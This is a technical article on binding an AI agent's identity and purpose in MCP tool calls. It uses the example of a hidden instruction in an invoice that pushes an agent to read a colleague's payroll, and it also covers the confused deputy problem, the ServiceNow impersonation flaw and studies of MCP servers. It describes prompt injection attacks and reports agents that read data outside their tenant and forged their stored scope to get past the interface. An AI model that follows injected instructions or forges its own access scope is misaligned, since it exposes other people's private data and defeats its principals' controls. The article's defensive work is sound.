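# Identity and purpose binding for AI agents acting on behalf of people

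## Principals, agents and tool calls

Identity and purpose binding is a family of security techniques for AI agents that act for people. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses tool calls on somebody's behalf. In a tool call, the model picks an outside service and writes the instruction that the service carries out. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. Binding fixes whom the agent acts for and why, so that the model's output cannot change either. This is needed because a language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and some of that material comes from strangers.

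For example, Ana, a clerk in a company's accounts department, asks an agent called ledger-assistant to reconcile the month's supplier invoices with the company's books. The agent reaches the books through a server, finance-records, which also holds payroll. Ana is allowed to read invoices but not her colleagues' pay. One of the invoices contains a hidden instruction for the agent to act as Ben, one of her colleagues, and read his payroll record.

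### From Ana's request to the server

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for discovering and calling tools. Its main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, the application Ana types into is called the host. A client inside the host exchanges messages with a server. The server offers tools, which are named operations such as reading a record.

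Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the sequence of a tool call. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema of accepted parameters. The host adds these and Ana's request to the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from. The model then selects a tool and writes the tool arguments, the values that fill the parameters. This output is only text until the client turns it into a request and sends it to finance-records. The client passes the result back to the model, which may then select another tool. If the result is an invoice, its text is now in the context alongside Ana's request, and nothing in the format prevents the model from following a sentence in the invoice as an order.

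In shortened form, a call to read one invoice might look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token for Ana>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_record

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_record",
            "arguments": {"record_id": "invoice-0412"},
            "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
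                      {"name": "ledger-assistant", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

The headers are above the blank line and the body is below it. The model supplies very little of the request, but the part it supplies determines which record the server opens.

| Value | Where it comes from | Can text in the model's context change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | The model writes them | Yes |
| Tool name, and the header that repeats it | The model selects it; the client copies it | Yes |
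| Any header that mirrors an argument | The model writes the value; the client copies it | Yes |
| Request number, method, protocol version | The client | No |
| Client name and version | The client | No, but the server cannot verify them |
| Access token | An authorization server issues it; the client attaches it | No, if the client keeps it away from the model |

A value's position in a request does not show where it came from. MCP lets a server designate certain parameters for the client to copy into headers, so that gateways and load balancers can route a request without parsing its body. If finance-records did this with an `employee` parameter, the gateway would receive a header containing whatever the model had written. The client's name does not come from the model, but it is no more reliable as evidence. Model Context Protocol describes it as self-reported and suitable for display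 and debugging, and advises against relying on it for security decisions.

The server can identify whose authority a request carries only from its access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one application access to another service without sharing a password. Ana approves the access in her browser, an authorization server issues a token, and the client sends that token in a header with every request. The server must refuse tokens issued for any other service, and none of these steps has to pass through the model.

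However, support for the scheme is optional, and the scheme covers only servers that the client reaches over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process and talks to the client over standard input and output takes its credentials from the environment instead. An agent with a tool for running shell commands in that environment may be able to print those credentials, which would remove the separation shown in the table.

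### Acting for someone

In *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) define authentication as confirming an entity's identity, and authorisation as determining what that identity may do. For example, finance-records authenticates Ana when it checks her token, and authorises the call when it finds that an accounts clerk may read invoices. South and colleagues argue that a service dealing with an agent should be able to verify that it is an agent, which person it acts for, and that this person has permitted the action. In their view, writing limits on the agent into its prompt does not achieve this, because prompts fail in various ways and the service never receives those limits.

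The acting identity is the name under which the server authorises a tool call: the principal and, where the system records it, the agent. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish two arrangements in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Under delegation, ledger-assistant acts for Ana but remains identifiable as a separate actor, so the server can log the call as "ledger-assistant, for Ana". Under impersonation, the receiving service cannot tell the agent from Ana and logs the call as "Ana". Impersonation in this technical sense is something an issuer may grant on purpose, not an attack, and the issuer may limit its scope, duration or number of uses. However, an auditor cannot later tell from the log whether Ana or her software opened a particular record. The action requested in the hidden sentence fits neither arrangement, because Ben has granted the agent no authority.

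Identifying who is acting does not establish why they need access. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that OAuth captures a person's consent once, when she grants access, while the agent may act hundreds of calls later and in ways she never pictured. Ana's token may well cover every supplier record the company holds, although she asked about only one month's invoices. A declared purpose is meant to narrow this access. It is a stated reason for access, and the enforcing system checks requests against what that reason permits. If the purpose is invoice reconciliation, a request for payroll fails, even if Ana has payroll rights of her own. The check is essential to the definition, because a reason that the server only logs does not restrict access.

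### The confused deputy

The weakness that the hidden sentence exploits is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. SYSX also held the company's billing file. One customer learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

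Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none of them adequate. The compiler could not simply refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Checking for the billing file's name would protect that file but leave other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen boolean operators. He concluded that the underlying problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart.

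A confused deputy is a program that someone leads to use its legitimate authority for the wrong party. Ambient authority makes this confusion possible. A program has ambient authority when it can perform a permitted action just by naming an object and an operation. The permission depends on which program is asking, and nothing in the request shows whom the program is acting for. *Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture on a version of the same case, attributes the problem to "too much ambient authority". Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

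Suppose the company runs ledger-assistant under a single service account that can read everything in finance-records, since staff from several departments use it. A request with the name of Ben's payroll record in `record_id` would then be enough to read it, just as the file name was enough to cause the harm at Tymshare. Ana's position is worse in one respect. At Tymshare, the customer who ran the compiler supplied the harmful name. Ana is honest, but her own agent takes the name from a supplier's document and sends it to the server while working on her task, so a filter on what she types would not catch it.

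The July version of MCP removed sessions, so a server that has to remember unfinished work now returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument on later calls. For servers that authenticate their callers, Model Context Protocol calls the handle "a name, not a capability" and advises checking on every call that the caller is authorised to use it. Without authentication, anyone who presents the handle gets access, so it advises making the handle hard to guess and limiting its lifetime.

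### Signatures, nonces and tokens

Several of the defences put identity into a message that the model cannot forge, and they rest on a few standard tools.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer combines the message with a private key to compute a short value, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the value was computed from that private key and that exact message. The check fails if even one character of the message is changed.

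A hash-based message authentication code, or HMAC, serves a similar purpose using one shared key. The sender computes a tag *t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the message *m* and sends it with the message. The receiver, who also has *k*, repeats the computation and checks that the result matches *t*. HMACs are fast, but since either party can produce a valid tag, neither can prove to an outsider which of them wrote the message.

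Both tools show that a message is genuine but not that it is new, so someone who captures a valid message can send it again. This is called replay. To let the receiver detect it, the sender includes a fresh nonce, a value used only once, in the protected part of each message. The receiver records the nonces it has accepted and rejects any message that repeats one.

An assertion is a signed statement by an issuer about who is acting, for whom, towards which service and until when. Its most familiar format is the JSON Web Token. IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, the internet standard for it, describes a compact set of claims, encoded as JSON, that the issuer can sign or protect with a message authentication code. A claim is one named field. The standard registers seven basic ones:

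- `iss` names the issuer, and `sub` the subject, the party whom the token is about.
- `aud` names the audience, the service that alone should accept the token.
- `exp` gives the time from which the receiver must reject the token, `nbf` the time before which it must do so, and `iat` the time of issue.
- `jti` is a unique identifier for the token itself.

Jones and colleagues add an `act` claim, which can name an agent acting for the subject. The signature on such a token authenticates its contents but not whoever presents it. MCP clients send bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

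### What the attacker can do

The attacker in Ana's case has no account on finance-records and no keys, but he can place text in the model's context, a technique usually called prompt injection. The text can arrive through an invoice, a web page, an e-mail, the result of another tool, or the metadata that servers publish about their own tools. Because metadata is one of these routes, Model Context Protocol requires clients not to trust tool annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

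The sentence about Ben may well have no effect on a given model. The threat model still assumes that text in the context can lead the model to write any tool call it is able to write. Every tool argument is therefore untrusted, including those the model normally fills in correctly. An argument such as `acting_as: "ben"` shows only that the model wrote "ben", and a server that accepts it as proof of who is calling makes the error called caller identity confusion.

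Even when the arguments are not trusted, the agent can still use what it reads, as it must to reconcile invoices. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates influence from authority. A retrieved document may supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory may supply evidence of who should receive it, but neither gains the power to approve further disclosure by entering the context. The supplier's invoice may determine what amount the agent compares with the books, but it has no authority over whose records the agent opens.

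The trusted side consists of the service that enforces the rules, the issuer of the assertions, the keys of both, and the client code that attaches Ana's token. The enforcing service may be finance-records itself or a gateway, a service outside the agent's control that checks each tool call before it runs. An attacker who steals a signing key or takes over the gateway can forge any identity, and binding does not protect against this.

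MCP has two safeguards relevant to this attack. Servers must validate all tool inputs, but `payroll-ben` would pass a schema check, which establishes only that `record_id` is a well-formed string. MCP also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse tool calls and that the client show them the inputs first. Ana might notice `payroll-ben` in such a prompt, or she might approve the call without checking it after processing dozens of invoices that afternoon.

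Even when every trusted part works, binding cannot block a harmful action that fits the approved identity and purpose. The hidden sentence could have asked the agent to mark a false invoice as reconciled, which requires neither Ben's name nor any purpose other than the one Ana gave.

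## Why a tool argument cannot establish who is asking

Suppose finance-records offers its tool with two parameters, `read_record(user_id, record_id)`, so that it can look up what a particular employee may see. The server reaches its database with one credential that can read every record. The only barrier between one employee and another is a check in the tool's own code:

```
def read_record(user_id, record_id):      # the model writes both values
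    record = database.fetch(record_id)    # this credential can read everything
    if not may_read(user_id, record):
        raise PermissionError
    return record
```

The function `may_read` applies the company's rules that accounts clerks may read invoices and all employees may read their own payroll records. While Ana's agent processes the invoices, the model writes `ana` and `invoice-0412`, and the check passes as it should. Then the hidden sentence enters the context. If the model follows it, the next call contains `ben` and `payroll-ben`. The code checks whether Ben may read his own payroll record, finds that he may, and returns the record to Ana's agent.

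Nothing malfunctioned. Ben's own agent would write the same two arguments if he asked to see his payslip, and the function has no other information about the caller. Ana's access token may well be in the request header, and the server may have verified it before admitting the call, but `may_read` never receives the token.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classes this kind of injection as an authorisation bypass, in which the attacker acts with the user's authority. A `user_id` argument lets the supplier who wrote the invoice act with the authority of anyone whose identifier he knows, including people who have never used the agent.

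### Format checks and instructions

A format check on `user_id` fails for the same reason as one on `record_id`: `ben` is well formed. Checking the value against the staff list also fails, because Ben is on the list. Long random identifiers would be harder to guess, but they would then be passwords, and the model would have to hold them in the same context as the supplier's text.

Another common idea is to tell the model in its standing instructions to always write `ana`. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) explains why this cannot guarantee security. The instruction is itself text in the context window, where it has the same standing as the attacker's text. The paper calls such an agent a stochastic deputy, meaning a confused deputy whose way of choosing actions does not guarantee a correct choice.

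Testing cannot show that a model will always resist the hidden sentence, because successful trials only put an upper bound on its failure rate. If the model resists in all 300 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate *p* is about 1%, from (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. At that rate, 10,000 calls made under the same conditions could still include 100 disclosures. The bound also applies only to the wording tested, and an attacker can use different wording.

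*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) assumes that a prompt injection has already worked and examines whether the software around the model then carries out the resulting tool call.

### An e-mail address as proof of identity

ServiceNow, which sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal workflows, made the same mistake with a value that no model had written. Its Virtual Agent API lets outside chat programs pass messages to ServiceNow's chatbot, and the company later extended the API to AI agents. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, reported that an outsider could use the API to act as any ServiceNow user.

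Costello gives two causes. The integrations shipped with the AI-agent application used the same secret in every customer's installation, so having the secret did not show that a caller was legitimate. They also linked an outside caller to a ServiceNow account using only the e-mail address in the request. A caller who had the secret and gave an administrator's address got a conversation under the administrator's account, without single sign-on or multi-factor authentication.

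In a demonstration, Costello got one of ServiceNow's ready-made AI agents to create a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the platform accepted the answer from the same conversation, so the impersonator could confirm his own request.

In MITRE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow confirms that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that person was entitled to do. The record lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow updated its hosted installations on 30 October, a week after the report, and published the record on 12 January 2026. According to CyberScoop, the company told the press that it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix.

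ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the agent used in the demonstration. AppOmni considers these fixes specific to this case, because a customer's own integrations may link accounts in the same way. It recommends multi-factor authentication whenever an outside user is linked to an account. The platform would then use the e-mail address only to determine which account holder to challenge, and the second factor to verify the requester's identity.

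### Taking the user from the token

The repair to `read_record` removes `user_id` from the tool. The model now sees a tool with one parameter, `read_record(record_id)`, and the server's own software supplies the rest:

```
def read_record(record_id, request):      # the model writes record_id only
    user = verify(request.access_token).subject
    record = database.fetch(record_id)
    if not may_read(user, record):
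        raise PermissionError
    return record
```

The `request` value does not appear in the server's published schema. The web framework passes it in, with the headers that Ana's client attached. `verify` checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry time before the code reads the subject from the token. The hidden sentence can still lead the model to write `payroll-ben`, but the code then checks whether Ana may read that record, and the call fails.

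| What the model writes | Original tool | Repaired tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's name and an invoice | Tests Ana's rights: allowed | Tests Ana's rights: allowed |
| Ana's name and Ben's payroll record | Tests Ana's rights: refused | Tests Ana's rights: refused |
| Ben's name and Ben's payroll record | Tests Ben's rights: allowed | Has no field for Ben's name; tests Ana's rights: refused |

Some frameworks keep the parameter and have the runtime fill it in where the model cannot reach it, which serves the same end.

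The user's name in a request must come only from the verified token. In the design that Baig and colleagues describe, a proxy in front of the server deletes every identity header the client supplies, so application code cannot accept one by mistake. During development, they found that their token parser's pattern for digits also matched Arabic-Indic and Devanagari digits, which Python converts to the same integers. Group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore grant access to the same customer's data. The parser now accepts only the digits 0 to 9, without leading zeros.

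The repaired tool still uses a credential that can read everything, so a colleague who writes a second tool and forgets the check exposes every record again. With *n* tools and *m* protected tables, there are roughly *n* × *m* places to forget it, and an omission produces no error message. Baig and colleagues therefore move the check into a layer below the tools. If a team is allowed to change the database, the tools' account can read only filtered views, and any query that bypasses them fails. Otherwise, all queries must go through one module that adds the filter and refuses raw SQL. This arrangement is weaker because code that bypasses the module can reach every customer's data.

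### Choosing an object and naming a principal

The repair still lets the model set `record_id`, although an attacker can influence it just as easily as `user_id`. `record_id` only selects an object, and the server can use an identity obtained elsewhere to decide whether the caller may have that object. `user_id` asserts a principal, and the original tool has no other identity to check it against. The server could keep `user_id` and reject any value that differs from the token's subject, but the argument would then be redundant.

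A tool argument that selects an object is safe only if the server checks whether the requester may have that object. Web developers call the flaw of omitting this check an insecure direct object reference. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) includes it among the old web flaws that attackers can now reach through a model. According to the paper, the flaw usually exists already in the component that receives the request, and the model turns an attacker's sentence into that request.

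Some arguments fall between the two kinds. Suppose Ana is allowed to read the books of two subsidiaries but has asked about only one, and the tool has a `subsidiary_id` parameter. The server checks the value against her verified rights, so a supplier cannot get the agent to read a third subsidiary's books, but he can still get it to read the books of the one she didn't ask about.

Baig and colleagues study this case for tenants, customers whose data is held in one shared system. Checking that the user may access the tenant named in a tool argument is sound when an ordinary program's code determines the tenant. When a model writes the argument, one successful prompt injection can reach the rows of every tenant the user may access, whichever one they were working on. That changes little for a clerk at one hotel, but someone who manages many hotels could lose data from all of them.

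Their experiment had 373 trials with eight model configurations. In one set of 41 trials, the researchers gave the agent a plausible pretext for reading data outside the current tenant, through a tool that checked the tenant argument correctly. The agent tried to read the data in 26 trials, and the server returned it every time. After the researchers removed the argument, the agent could no longer make such a request through a tool call. In 12 of 56 trials, however, it bypassed the interface by forging the scope, which was stored where the agent could write to it. Removing an argument therefore protects the data only if the agent cannot change the value that replaces it.

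For people who do need several tenants, Baig and colleagues propose a tool, called first, that lists the permitted ones, and a server-side check on the one selected. The check prevents the selection of a tenant the person has no right to use. But if the model makes the selection, the injected text can again influence which of the permitted tenants it opens. To keep Ana's agent to one subsidiary, somebody other than the model must choose the subsidiary.

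### Caller identity confusion

A server may ask for no user name at all and still act on the wrong person's authority. The term caller identity confusion comes from Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, a study from March. They use it for any server that lets an authorisation obtained for one caller cover calls from another. They found three patterns in MCP servers:

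- **No authorisation.** The server carries out every tool call it receives.
- **Cached authorisation.** The server obtains authorisation once, stores the resulting credentials, and uses them for every later call, whoever sends it.
- **Caller-bound authorisation.** The server ties the authorisation to a particular caller and requires a new one when another caller appears.

If finance-records followed the cached pattern, the server would keep Ana's credentials in memory after she logged in at nine. At ten, a call from somebody else's agent would run with Ana's rights. The sender would need only a network connection to the server, not her password, her token or a hidden sentence. Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the position of MCP servers, which take requests from a language model. A conventional application passes its user's identity along with each request, but an MCP server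 cannot count on a language model to do so, and developers store an authorisation to spare people repeated logins. The researchers regard this as a fault in how developers build servers, not in the MCP specification.

MCPAuthChecker is a tool built to find this problem in source code. It first locates where an incoming tool call starts to run, which is difficult because developers register tools in many ways, seven of which it covers. From there it follows the chain of function calls to sensitive operations such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service. Along each path it looks for authorisation checks and records whether they run once or on every call, and whether they depend on the caller. If a path contains a check whose effect is unclear from the code, it starts the server, sends it a controlled call and observes whether the operation succeeds.

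On a sample of 100 projects that the researchers also examined by hand, it detected 92.3% of the authorisation checks in Python projects, with a false positive rate of 4.2%, and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

They ran it on 6,137 publicly available server projects and classified 2,846 of them, or 46.4%, as vulnerable because authorisation was missing, cached or reused. Adding up their breakdown gives 1,279 servers with no authorisation, 242 that authorised once and reused the result, and 1,639 that checked while running but relied on state held in memory or applied the checks inconsistently. These figures sum to more than 2,846, so some servers evidently count under more than one type. The breakdown also lists 2,554 secure servers, which leaves 737 unaccounted for. About 53% of the classified servers are vulnerable. Popular projects were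 no safer, as only 23 of the 66 classified projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, were secure.

These findings are about code, not live services, and the researchers ran their tests on their own machines. Many MCP servers run as a local process for one person, so they have only one caller unless someone makes them reachable by others. The 46.4% also does not measure how many servers accept a user name as an argument, as the original `read_record` does. MCPAuthChecker examines whether authorisation depends on tool input, but the study does not count servers that accept a user name separately.

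Huang and colleagues propose fixing this by creating a separate session for each connection, tying the token and the caller's identity to it, and checking every call against it. Their sample code identifies the caller by comparing a stored identifier with a client name passed in when the connection opens. Unless something else authenticates that name, any caller can supply the expected one, which is the same problem as with `user_id`. The July version of MCP removed protocol sessions, so a server that follows that version has to verify the token on each request, as the repaired `read_record` does.

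### Whether the token deserves trust

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and received valid replies from 7,973 servers. A manual check of 100 of these found one false positive.

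| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server in the first row has no verified identity to use instead of `user_id`. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, and anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and telephone numbers. A fixed key authenticates whoever holds it, so if several employees share one, the server still cannot distinguish Ana from Ben.

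OAuth gives the server a named user, but the name is only as reliable as the process that issues the token. The authorization server sends a short-lived code through the user's browser to a return address, and the client exchanges the code for a token. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and confirmed 325 flaws, at least one in every server. On 114 servers, an anonymous party could register a client with any return address, including one the attacker controls. On 81, a client could omit or weaken PKCE, which ties the code to the client that requested it. An attacker who exploits such flaws, usually by persuading the victim to open a link and approve access, may obtain a valid token in the victim's name. If the victim is Ana, the repaired `read_record` will receive a genuine token in her name and give the attacker everything she may read.

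The result for the 119 servers does not carry over to all 2,428 that use OAuth. The researchers tested only servers that let clients register automatically, and they had to leave out most of those because of duplicates, failed connections or company access controls. The search did not cover servers on private networks, where a company would normally keep its payroll.

One of the flaws repeats the `user_id` mistake inside the login process. Seven servers stored the return address in a value that travels through the user's browser, and did not check the value for changes when it came back. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the server keep the address and send the browser only an opaque reference to it.

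## Fixing identity and purpose when the agent starts

The repaired `read_record` takes Ana's name from a token that her client sends with every request. If a tool server works for only one person, a company can set that person's name before the model reads anything. In launch binding, a trusted program called the launcher establishes who Ana is and what she wants done, then starts a copy of the tool server for her alone with her identity and purpose already set. The model can call the server's tools, but none of them has a parameter for the person or the purpose.

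At Ana's company, finance-records therefore changes from one web service for all staff to a small program that the launcher starts separately for each person.

### From login to tool call

Ana's task would run as follows:

1. Ana logs in to the launcher through the company's single sign-on. On a form, she selects invoice reconciliation as the purpose and North, one of her two subsidiaries.
2. The launcher checks that she may do this work for North. It then obtains a database credential that carries only Ana's rights and expires after an hour.
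3. The launcher starts finance-records as a new process and passes it Ana's name, the purpose, the subsidiary and the location of the credential.
4. finance-records reads these settings once. If one is missing, it exits instead of choosing a default.
5. The launcher connects the agent to the new process. The agent requests the list of tools and receives `read_record`, whose schema contains only `record_id`.
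6. On every call, finance-records combines the model's `record_id` with the settings it read at the start.
7. When Ana finishes, the launcher stops the process and cancels the credential.

In step 3, the launcher might generate these settings:

```
{"command": "/opt/finance/finance-records",
 "env": {"ACTING_FOR": "ana",
         "PURPOSE": "invoice-reconciliation",
         "SUBSIDIARY": "north",
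         "CREDENTIAL_FILE": "/run/finance/task-7f3c/credential"}}
```

The server's side is short:

```
# runs once, before the first message arrives
bound = read_settings("ACTING_FOR", "PURPOSE", "SUBSIDIARY")
database = connect(read_settings("CREDENTIAL_FILE"))
if database.user() != bound.acting_for:
    exit("the credential belongs to somebody else")

# runs on every call; the model writes record_id only
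def read_record(record_id):
    record = database.fetch(record_id)
    if not may_read(bound.acting_for, record):  raise PermissionError
    if record.subsidiary != bound.subsidiary:   raise PermissionError
    if not permits(bound.purpose, record):      raise PermissionError
    return record
```

A request for `payroll-ben` fails, as it did with the repaired tool. A request for Ana's own payslip passes the check on her rights but fails the purpose check. A request for an invoice from her other subsidiary also fails, although her access token would have allowed it. Ana chose the subsidiary on a form, so no text in the model's context could influence the choice.

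The name in `ACTING_FOR` is weak protection by itself. If finance-records connected to the database with an account that can read everything, anyone able to start the program with `ACTING_FOR=ben` would get Ben's records. If the database accepts the program's credential only for Ana, changing the name produces an error and no data. The database usually can't enforce the purpose this way, because an ordinary database account has no field for it. The purpose therefore restricts access only as long as every call goes through finance-records' code.

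### Credentials for local MCP servers

MCP's stdio transport, named after a program's standard input and output streams, suits this arrangement. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes one message per line to its input and reads the replies from its output. This transport has no headers, so it can't carry Ana's token in an `Authorization` header.

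The server should instead take its credentials from the environment, a set of named values that a process receives from the process that starts it. This is a recommendation, not an absolute requirement, and the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol uses the same wording.

The rule does not specify whose credential the environment should contain. A developer could comply with either a key that belongs to Ana and expires in an hour or a permanent key that can read the whole payroll. In many installations, the client is the launcher. It starts whatever servers a configuration file lists, so the binding is only as reliable as that file.

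### The stateless revision of July 2026

Until July, an MCP server could also tie identity to a session. It would verify Ana's token when the session opened, give her client a session identifier, and treat later requests with that identifier as hers. The protocol's revision of 28 July removed this option (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). That revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software.

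| | November 2025 revision | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Access token over HTTP | Client sends it with every request | No change |
| Credentials over stdio | Server takes them from the environment | No change |
| Protocol version and client capabilities | Client sends them once, in an opening handshake | Client sends them with every request |
| Session identifier | Server may assign one, which the client repeats in a header | Removed |
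| State needed across several calls | Server can store it under the session identifier | Server returns a handle, which the model passes back as an argument |

Sessions were an unreliable place to keep an identity. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions from MCP, reports that clients never agreed on how long a session should last. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one for as long as they ran. The session manager in MCP's Python developer kit also selected a session by its identifier alone, without checking that the requester had opened it. Another logged-in user who obtained Ana's session identifier could have taken over her session.

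The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* now requires each request to contain everything the server needs to process it. A server must not rely on earlier requests over the same connection to establish the client's identity. Servers that already verified the token on every HTTP request need no change to meet this requirement. Descope, another seller of login software, reaches the same conclusion in *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* (2026).

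Few servers seem to have depended on sessions for identity. Alexander used a language model to classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source server projects. In 90.0% of them, the application code never referred to the session identifier. The code stored application data under the identifier in 2.5% of projects and tied authentication data to it in 0.5%, or about five projects. The sample covers only public code, so companies' private servers may differ.

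Servers that stored data under a session identifier now have to protect handles instead. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends storing the data under a combined key, `<user_id>:<handle>`, with the user ID taken from the verified token. Ben's agent would then find nothing if it used Ana's handle. Descope notes that the earlier guidance had the same rule for session identifiers, but considers the new version easier to overlook because a handle looks like an ordinary business identifier, such as a shopping cart number.

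For identity, launch binding over stdio remains compatible with the stateless design. The finance-records server reads Ana's name before the first message arrives, so it doesn't need to infer her identity from earlier requests. The specification also directs stdio servers to get credentials from the environment.

Fixing the purpose at launch is harder to reconcile with the Model Context Protocol revision, which recommends that clients not tie the lifetime of a stdio process to a single task or conversation. An ordinary client may therefore keep finance-records running and send Ana's next task to the same process. If the launcher started it for reconciliation and Ana now asks about her payslip, the server refuses, which is only a nuisance. If the launcher started it for a payroll query and Ana then turns to invoices, a hidden instruction in an invoice can lead the agent to access payroll records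 that her new task does not need. A company that fixes the purpose at launch has to depart from the recommendation and let the launcher decide when each process ends. The alternative is to include the purpose in each request.

The revision also deprecates Roots, a feature that lets a client tell a server which directories to work in. Model Context Protocol suggests replacing it with tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration. These replacements differ in security because a directory set in the server's configuration is fixed at launch, while a directory passed as a tool parameter is written by the model.

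### Parameters that the runtime fills in

A server with many users cannot fix one name at launch, but it can still keep the name out of the model's hands. MCP Toolbox, Google's open-source server for giving agents access to databases, has a feature called authenticated parameters. Google's *AuthServices* explains that Toolbox takes the identity token supplied by the client and replaces the parameter in the tool call with a field from that token. In Google's *Generic OIDC Auth*, the sample configuration takes `user_id` from the subject claim. Adapted to Ana's company, it might look like this:

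```
statement: SELECT * FROM payslips WHERE user_id = $1 AND month = $2
parameters:
  - name: user_id
    authServices:
      - name: company-login
        field: sub          # from the verified token
  - name: month             # from the model
```

Before using the token, Toolbox checks its signature, expiry time, audience and scopes (the kinds of access it grants). If Ana's agent requests a payslip under this configuration, the query runs with Ana's identifier, even if the model writes a different one.

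Toolbox also has a feature called authorized invocation, which rejects calls without a valid token but does not narrow the query. A tool that used only this feature would accept Ana's call, then run the same query for her as for anyone else.

The value can come from any claim that the issuer includes in the token. *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, part of the documentation for the AI application framework Genkit, has an example that fills in both a user and a tenant from the token. This keeps an agent to one tenant only if the issuer put a single tenant in the token. Somebody has to choose that tenant at login, just as Ana chose North on the launcher's form.

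LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, lets a developer mark a tool argument as injected. The library leaves the argument out of the schema the model receives, and the application supplies the value from its memory when the tool runs. The tool relies on the application to have authenticated the user correctly, whereas in Toolbox the server verifies a token itself.

A model can write a parameter even if the schema leaves it out. For example, a hidden instruction can cause it to add a `user_id` field. The runtime must therefore overwrite any such value, not just supply one when the field is empty.

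### Row-level security in the database

Runtime-filled parameters, like checks in a tool's own code, protect only the queries that use them. Row-level security moves the `user_id` condition into the database, which then adds it to every query on the table. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a policy for the company's records could look like this:

```
ALTER TABLE records ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

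CREATE POLICY by_person ON records FOR SELECT USING (
    owner = current_setting('app.person', true)
    OR (kind = 'invoice'
        AND is_clerk(current_setting('app.person', true))));

-- finance-records runs this once, when it connects
SELECT set_config('app.person', 'ana', false);
```

`app.person` is a session variable, so it lasts as long as the database connection. After finance-records sets it, even `SELECT * FROM records` returns only invoices and Ana's own records. If no program has set the variable, the comparison with `owner` matches nothing, and the query returns no rows, provided that `is_clerk` rejects an empty name.

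Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes a similar arrangement for MCP requests to Oracle databases. Fields from the access token, including the subject, become available in the database session, where developers can use them to filter rows. Oracle can also record them in its audit log, so an auditor can link a query to a person even when many people share the same database account.

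In PostgreSQL, any SQL that runs on the connection can change a custom session variable such as `app.person`. If the agent has a tool that accepts raw SQL, a hidden instruction can lead it to set the variable to `ben` and then read Ben's payslip. Ana's launch settings avoid this if each employee has a separate database account and the policy checks which account logged in, because a query cannot change that. The drawbacks are more accounts to manage and less sharing of connections.

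PostgreSQL also skips the policies for superusers and, by default, for the table's owner, so finance-records must connect as neither. Shared servers usually keep connections open and reuse them, so if a server sets Ana's name for a whole connection, Ben's next request may run under her name. Setting the variable for one transaction at a time prevents this, but every query then has to run inside a transaction that sets it.

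### Workload identity and Linux's login user ID

Companies that run many programs often give each one its own identity, called a workload identity. The platform that starts a program issues it a short-lived credential that identifies it, so developers don't have to store a password in its settings. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the credential is a signed token that names a service account. Stacklok's *Authentication and authorization* describes how ToolHive, a product for running MCP servers, validates these tokens against the cluster's keys and checks that each token's audience is the server receiving it.

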